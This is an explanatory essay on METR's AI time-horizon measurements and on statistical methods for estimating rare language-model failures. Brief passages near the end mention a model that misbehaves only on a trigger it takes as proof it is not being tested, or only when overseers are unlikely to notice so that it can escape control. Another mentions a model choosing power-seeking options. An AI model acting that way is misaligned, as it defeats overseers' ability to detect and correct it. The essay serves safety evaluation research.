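Item response theory is a set of statistical methods best known from educational testing. It predicts whether a person will answer a question correctly from the gap between the person's ability, A, and the question's difficulty, D:

P(correct) = sigmoid(b(A − D)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. The slope b sets how quickly that chance changes as the gap between ability and difficulty grows. With ability two units above difficulty, the chance is 88% for a slope of 1 and 98% for a slope of 2. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the table of right and wrong answers, so the scale has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, uses such a scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity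 of AI time horizons* that the lack of a natural unit makes the index harder to interpret than METR's measure.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave the scale a unit. In METR's version, the logarithm of the human completion time t stands in for difficulty, and the logarithm of the horizon h stands in for ability:

p = sigmoid(b(log h − log t))

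Each language model has its own h and its own slope b, whereas in exams the slope usually belongs to the question. To find the task length for any success rate p, take the log-odds of both sides and solve for t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b(log h − log t)

log t = log h − (1/b) × log(p/(1 − p))

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At p = 50%, the bracket equals 1 and t = h. At 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so a shallow slope puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% one. For a model with h = 12 hours:

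| Slope b | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Predicted failures on one-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 71 minutes | 20 seconds | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 154 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 0.3% |

All these figures come from the same two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that a model that improves on very long tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because the curve becomes shallower. He thinks measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% success at any length.

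A two-hour time horizon means that an AI agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people around two hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average over tasks of similar length, so the agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

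### The tasks, the weights and the bootstrap

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR typically runs each language model eight times on each task and scores every run as a pass or a fail.

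To get the human times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

METR then finds the h and b that make the observed results most likely, giving each task a weight of 1/√(family size). Each task in a family of 16 therefore counts a quarter as much as a task on its own, and the whole family counts as much as four single tasks. Without these weights, the family would count as much as 16 single tasks, even though its tasks may all test nearly the same skill.

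The confidence interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. Each repetition recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons forms the interval. Because the bootstrap resamples tasks as well as runs, the interval describes uncertainty about a wider population of tasks, as a standard error for generalized accuracy does.

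Resampling only the runs would give a much narrower interval. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been only about 60% if the runs had been independent given the fitted curve.

### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program did not find the most likely values of h and b. For each language model it maximized

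10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − b²

The second term is a form of regularization that penalizes steep slopes. Analysts often use regularization to stop a model from fitting noise, but this penalty pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that task length made no difference to the chance of success. METR now says that pulling slopes towards zero was not well motivated. It corrected the mistake by changing the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

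The penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which lowered most 80% horizons. It raised the 50% horizon for strong models and lowered it for weak ones. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly fix its curve at success rates above 50%, and a flatter curve through those data reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most of the data lie below 50%, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

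Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 to 12 hours. This drop is small compared with the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. However, the bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake, because every repetition applied the same penalty.

### How failures on easy tasks raise the estimate

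METR also found that the 50% horizon under the corrected model can fall when results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

The cause is that the curve gives failures on short tasks a very low probability. With h = 12 hours and a slope of 0.9, it predicts about one failure in 370 runs at one-minute tasks. A capable language model may fail more often than that for reasons that have little to do with length, such as misreading an instruction. Suppose it fails in 2% of the runs. Each failure sharply lowers the likelihood because the curve made it so improbable, so the fit moves to a shallower slope of about 0.6, which predicts a failure rate of 1.9%.

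The curve still has to match the results on longer tasks. Suppose the model succeeds in 62% of runs on tasks of about 5.3 hours. A curve through that point reaches 50% at about 9 hours if its slope is 0.9, and at about 12 hours if its slope is 0.6. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data at long task lengths to limit how high the shallower curve stays. Opus 4.6 was the only model with a substantial reduction in this test, probably because it was closest to the suite's upper limit.

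The same problem is a reason to read the transcripts of failures on very short tasks. If a formatting fault or a broken tool caused those failures, it could add hours to the estimated horizon.

### Other checks on the 12 hours

METR tried about ten other curves. Some allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, for instance by capping the chance of success at 99.5%, and others follow the observed success rates without assuming any formula. Across reasonable methods, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

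To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted each language model's results on it. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best. METR had first tried pulling the slopes towards their average, which resembles partial pooling, and predictions kept improving the harder it pulled. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is a little over 8 hours, about 30% below the published figure. The better predictions make a good statistical case for the lower figure.

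A second check left out the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, since a model may have seen them in training. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its runs, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon estimate.

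The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

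METR also used SIMEX, in which it added extra random noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to the result without any noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is rough, because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

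| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | just over 8 hours |
| Adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy human times | 5 h 20 min |

All the figures lie in the lower part of the published interval, and the last is only just inside it. A single number for this model should therefore probably be below 12 hours.

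### Why the choice of tasks matters most

METR concludes that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. When it moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. (These figures predate the March correction.) METR had also switched testing software, but found that this explained relatively little of the change.

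The horizon's estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. The two suites therefore measure slightly different quantities, although both results are called the "50% time horizon".

The bootstrap intervals do not account for how the horizon differs between the tasks in METR's suite and other kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually than for software tasks. A client who wants an agent to test office software through its graphical interface would learn little from a horizon measured on programming.

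### How much the trend depends on a few tasks

In 2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly one to four hours. Critics pointed out that only 14 of the 170 tasks in the original suite were in that range, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Published descriptions also showed that the tasks were mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, so a developer could improve its model's score by training on similar tasks, even without intending to influence the measurement.

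Kwa accepts that the shortage of long tasks had become a problem. He says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, originally estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He argues that the important result was the long-run trend, not the horizon of any one model. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so moderate errors in individual horizons change the trend very little.

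A calculation supports Kwa on the long-run trend, but not on recent changes in speed. With a doubling every seven months, the horizon doubles about ten times in six years. If METR overestimated the last model's horizon by a factor of two, an analyst who compared only the first and last models would count eleven doublings and get a doubling time of about 6.4 months. Over one year with a doubling every four months, the same error would turn three doublings into four and shorten the estimated doubling time to three months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, was therefore right that the apparent acceleration around Opus 4.6 could be a statistical artifact. Kwa also passes on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times. If METR systematically misjudged how long those tasks take people, it may have misjudged the acceleration in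 2025 too.

Forecasts are even more fragile. In one reanalysis of METR's data with item response theory, four shapes for the growth of ability over time fitted almost equally well but gave widely different forecasts, because one levelled off and two accelerated. METR replies that, for models from 2019 to March 2025, exponential growth in the horizon fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. It considers a curve that levels off a poor choice because there has been no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in the data would produce very different plateaus. These are good reasons not to publish an estimated plateau, but they do not rule out a plateau. Kwa himself warns that a well-known forecast based on time horizons can put the first fully automated AI programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on one assumption about future growth.

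### Does ten times longer mean the same everywhere?

METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in task length as an equal increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting difficulty vary with task length along a flexible curve, shared by all 26 language models in their data. Difficulty hardly increased for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

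Their models predicted held-out task families better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 of their accuracy measures, and the shared-slope curve itself beat METR's standard method on 11. Much of the improvement came from language models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the result changes the history of the trend more than the estimates for today's leading models.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into a task length. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from their better-fitting statistical model did. METR's horizons may therefore be a good guide to which models are more capable on the suite, even where their values in minutes or hours are misleading.

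### Reliability, realism and longer tasks

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is no guide to reliable performance. This is a strong objection to using the 50% horizon to decide what to delegate, and Kwa agrees that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The calculation for a 50% horizon of 12 hours gave an 80% horizon of only one to three hours.

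In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people whose times it used were a small, unrepresentative group. METR describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. It also says the times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project. This matters for a company comparing an agent with its own experienced staff, who would finish many of the tasks sooner.

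Data from real work give a much lower estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If the two groups are placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is extrapolated a long way from only two points, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He gives about nine minutes for Google's internal tasks.

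Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. The benchmark estimates are extrapolated from another capability index, because METR's suite could no longer measure the strongest models. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. Part of the gap Naam found comes from the human times, since experts in their own field may work up to ten times faster than the programmers METR used as its baseline. Even after correcting for a tenfold difference, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times too long for this kind of work.

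Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

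Adding longer tasks helps fill in the missing data on the right of the curve, but human times for those tasks are harder to measure because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. Researchers would need to check that relationship for longer tasks before comparing a horizon of several weeks with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

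## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

A time horizon extrapolates from tasks a model has attempted to longer ones. Estimating rare failures requires extrapolating from test queries to deployment, because people will use a successful product far more often than anyone can test it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 query in 100,000. The chance that 1,000 independent test queries produce no harmful answer is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. At a million queries a day, the model would give about ten harmful answers a day.

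### What a clean test can show

A test without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is θ, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

n × log(1 − θ) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small θ, log(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs the bound is 0.3%, and a failure rate that high would mean 3,000 failures a day in a system handling a million queries a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, and a single failure among them raises it to about 4.7/n. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives almost the same bound.

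The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that the queries resemble those in deployment, and that the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n). Repeating queries can weaken the bound much more. If the 1,000 clean runs are ten runs on each of 100 queries, and each query either always fails or never fails, they count as only 100 independent runs and the bound is 3%.

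### Rare queries and rare responses

The per-query failure probability is the chance that one sampled response to a given query is unwanted. A model's overall failure rate is the average of this probability over all the queries it receives. An overall rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, or that 1 query in 100,000 fails every time. Repeating an ordinary query often enough would reveal the problem only in the first case.

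In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how many more requests receive a harmful answer when a model answers them many times instead of once. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark and used an autograder to judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of requests received a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had received at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

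These shares depend heavily on the autograder. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer in a set of 10,000 harmless ones. False alarms can't have been that common for every model, or the Olmo figure would have been much higher. The per-query failure probability is less sensitive to false alarms, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to it.

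Evaluators have three main ways to estimate rates that are too low to count directly, and each depends on an assumption that the test itself cannot confirm:

| Method | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value extrapolation | Measure how close each test query comes to failing, and extend the trend among the highest values | The trend continues, and the test includes the kinds of query that fail most in deployment |
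| Importance sampling | Sample from an altered distribution where failures are common, and reweight the results | The altered distribution produces every important kind of failure often enough |
| Activation extrapolation | Fit a distribution to the model's internal activity, and calculate the chance of failure under it | The fitted distribution remains accurate far beyond the observed data |

### Extrapolating from the queries closest to failure

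Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed the extrapolation method, mostly at Anthropic. They estimate the per-query failure probability p for each test query and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and becomes infinite at p = 1, so a straight line through the scores can never predict a probability above 100%. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the share S of queries that score above ψ falls roughly exponentially once ψ is high enough:

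log S ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score ψ(n) that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve, then convert the score back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose one test query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.1%. A line through these two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4.

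| One query in | has a failure probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

A straight line through log p instead of ψ would have reached 100% at one query in a million. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale, and a straight line fits the two measured points perfectly on either scale.

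Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among n deployment queries, which they estimate as p(n). The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n)

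The chance of at least one failure can be high even when each query is very unlikely to fail. For 100,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, it is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed target answer, which they could calculate without sampling. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

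| Quantity | Extrapolation from the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. According to Jones and colleagues, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer with a single forecast would not know which group it belonged to. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the extrapolation underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

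The errors were much smaller in two other experiments. In one, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed 50%. In the other, they varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how often it chose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. On questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad option the more likely one, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28 respectively. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers might not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

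Repeated sampling adds back many of the runs that extrapolation is meant to avoid. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 runs. If the evaluator instead ran 100,000 different queries once each and saw no failures, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the average failure rate, without any assumption about the trend. Extrapolation is more useful when the evaluator can calculate p with little compute, or when the deployment is too large for any direct test.

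Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A line through ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test, and the method does not yet give an uncertainty range. Most of the deployments they simulated were at most a thousand times larger than the test, whereas popular models answer billions of queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so they did not study the effect of users finding new applications or attackers adapting to the model.

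Even without such a change, a test can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the fitted line would describe only the ordinary queries. At a million queries a day, about 100 would be of the rare kind, and about 50 of those would fail.

### Sampling where failures are common

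Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Let p(y) be the probability that the model under test gives response y, and q(y) the probability that an altered model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

Σ p(y) × h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the altered model, in which each failure counts with the weight p(y)/q(y). Suppose there are only four possible responses:

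| Response | Failure? | Model under test, p | Altered model, q | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.9899 | 0.5 | not needed |
| B | no | 0.01 | 0.1 | not needed |
| C | yes | 0.00009 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| D | yes | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The true failure rate is 0.00009 + 0.00001, or 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 samples from the altered model, the evaluator would expect about 300 of C and 100 of D, which give

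(300 × 0.0003 + 100 × 0.0001)/1,000 = 0.0001

The standard error is about 4% of the failure rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million runs for the same precision, and there is a 90% chance that 1,000 ordinary runs would include no failures.

The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can, but a single test can be far off if the altered model rarely produces one of the original's main failures. Suppose D makes up nine-tenths of the original model's failures, with p = 0.00009, but the altered model produces it only once in 100,000 samples. The weight of D is then 9. About 99% of tests with 1,000 samples would contain no D and give an estimate of 0.00001, which is ten times too low. The other 1% would contain a D and give an estimate of about 0.009, which is 90 times too high. An evaluator who runs one test will therefore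 almost certainly get an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error in the data.

Long responses make the weights unstable, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight after 200 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of about 17,000. A few samples with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

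### Importance sampling on real models

Angell and colleagues kept their altered models close to the originals by blending in some of the originals' token probabilities, which also ensured that every possible failure could occur. They then chose the version whose estimates were likely to vary least. With 1,000 samples per query, the results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also used it to estimate how often two models flattered users or made up facts. In those tests, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

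The comparison with ordinary sampling covers only part of the range, because it left out queries that had produced no failure in 10,000 ordinary samples. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce only about ten failures in 10,000 samples, and observing ten gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The evidence that the method is accurate is therefore good for failure probabilities near 1 in 1,000 and weak below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no practical number of ordinary samples could confirm.

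Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning. The wording often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 alternatives. The failure probability for one wording is a poor predictor of how the model will respond to other wordings of the same request.

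To forecast the risk from new queries, the researchers divided the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if one query in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, the chance that 5,000 new queries include at least one such query is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The forecasts from the evaluation set closely matched the results in the deployment set.

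This result is encouraging, but the random split made the forecast easier. If the researchers assigned each version of a request separately, the chance that all 25 versions went to the deployment set was 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500. Almost every request in the deployment set would then have had other versions in the evaluation set. The experiment shows that the method can forecast the effect of new wordings, but a client also needs to know about new requests. Putting all the versions of a request on the same side of the split would test whether the method can forecast those too.

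The method needs access to a model's weights, so an outside evaluator could not use it on a closed model without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They give a formula for longer conversations but did not test it. For the security agent, the importance weights would have to cover every message in a run, so they would vary even more than they do for one long answer.

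### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

Importance sampling only works if it produces examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether an evaluator could estimate a failure's probability without finding an example. In the general problem, which they named low probability estimation, the evaluator has a model, a precise description of how inputs are generated and a yes-or-no property of the output. The evaluator must estimate how often the property occurs when ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

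It might be possible to estimate a failure's probability without finding an input that causes it. As an extreme example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit string is practically impossible, so importance sampling would fail. But if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the string's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only after a very specific signal, perhaps one it treats as proof that it isn't being tested, could be almost as hard to catch by searching.

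Wu and Hilton tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They established the true values with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

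Two of the four methods used importance sampling over inputs, and the other two used activation extrapolation. The more successful extrapolation method takes the model's internal activations just before it outputs a token and splits them into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every observed a with every observed b. Suppose a rare token appears only if a + b exceeds 10, and none of 1,000 observed pairs does. Recombining them gives a million pairs, and if 12 of those exceed 10, the estimate is 12 in a million. This estimate can be wrong because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, particularly at extreme values.

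Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still want to develop activation extrapolation because it could help make failures rarer. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers already find bad inputs and train on them. Activation extrapolation needs no examples of failure, so it could reduce failures that nobody has triggered.

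The ranking of the methods depends on how researchers score errors. Wu and Hilton used a score that penalises a tenfold underestimate by 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate by 1.4. The score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. The importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method overestimated.

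Parulekar and Liu added a staged method that breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities, so a 1 in a billion event might become nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each. At each step, the program keeps the simulated internal states that came closest to producing the token and explores around them. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the staged method did best on two of the three models and tied with recombination on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination did better because its errors were usually overestimates. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer recombination, although it gives more false alarms. The staged method also relies on a simplified distribution of internal states, and some of its worst underestimates came from errors in that distribution's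 tails.

AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the agenda for the Alignment Project research programme, asks researchers to improve on these results. The concern is that a model trying to escape human control might misbehave only on the few occasions when its overseers are unlikely to notice. The agenda invites new methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmark and asks whether their approach could help researchers use information already inside a model to find the situations that would lead it to misbehave. The Alignment Project also gave a grant to Angell and colleagues.

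These experiments are still far from supporting a safety claim about a working product. Wu and Hilton's inputs consisted of independently chosen tokens, and their failures were single tokens that a simple filter could block. The failures that worry evaluators usually involve long answers or sequences of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe other work from 2026 that estimates the probability of rare outputs without sampling, but it applies to untrained networks with random weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that existing rare-event methods typically limit the kind of failure, fix the prompt or require access to a model's internals. It adds that OpenAI's simulations of deployment cover realistic prompts but lose precision as failures become very rare.

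### Training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They divide the error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts into three parts. The first is sampling noise in the test queries, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second is curvature, since the highest scores may not follow a straight line. The third arises when the test lacks a rare, risky kind of query, which makes the forecast too low. If a model's behaviour on common queries is a poor guide to its behaviour on the rare ones, no forecasting method can correct this third error from common queries alone.

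They also found underestimates with data from real chatbot conversations. Using messages marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Their solution is to fine-tune the model to minimize the forecast error. At each step, the program splits a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set. It makes a forecast from the test set, compares it with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

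One experiment used a game in which a model must keep a password secret. A particularly risky kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the queries, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. The new training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model to lower its risk, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where a simulated agent had to avoid traps on a grid, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, no better than the 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. After a further correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

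Training a model to reduce forecast error can make the model less safe. In an early version of the password experiment, the highest probability of revealing a new password rose from about 11% to over 50%, and this was part of the reason the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking training signals that would raise the risk on any query. With that restriction, the worst-case risk fell about as much as it did when they trained the model directly to reduce risk.

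A model could also lower its measured risk without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model might have learned to reveal the password later. The researchers therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a larger model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies, in 170 of them only after the first token. The other two versions, one trained for forecasting and one for lower risk, never revealed it. If the replies were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 2,700 on each of those two versions' rates for such prompts. Forecasting methods not used in the training also became more accurate.

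These checks make it unlikely that training spoiled the forecast in the password game. The evidence is weaker for ordinary use. In the first attempts on real toxic messages, both the new method and direct risk reduction ruined the models' replies, because a safeguard meant to preserve normal behaviour was applied to the wrong token. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3, but the forecast improved on only 33 of 40 new sets of messages. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested only kinds of query that had appeared in training, and they warn that training against any risk score can make it a worse measure of the harm it represents. A developer that uses this method should therefore reserve some kinds of query and at least one separate measure of harm for an outside evaluator to test.

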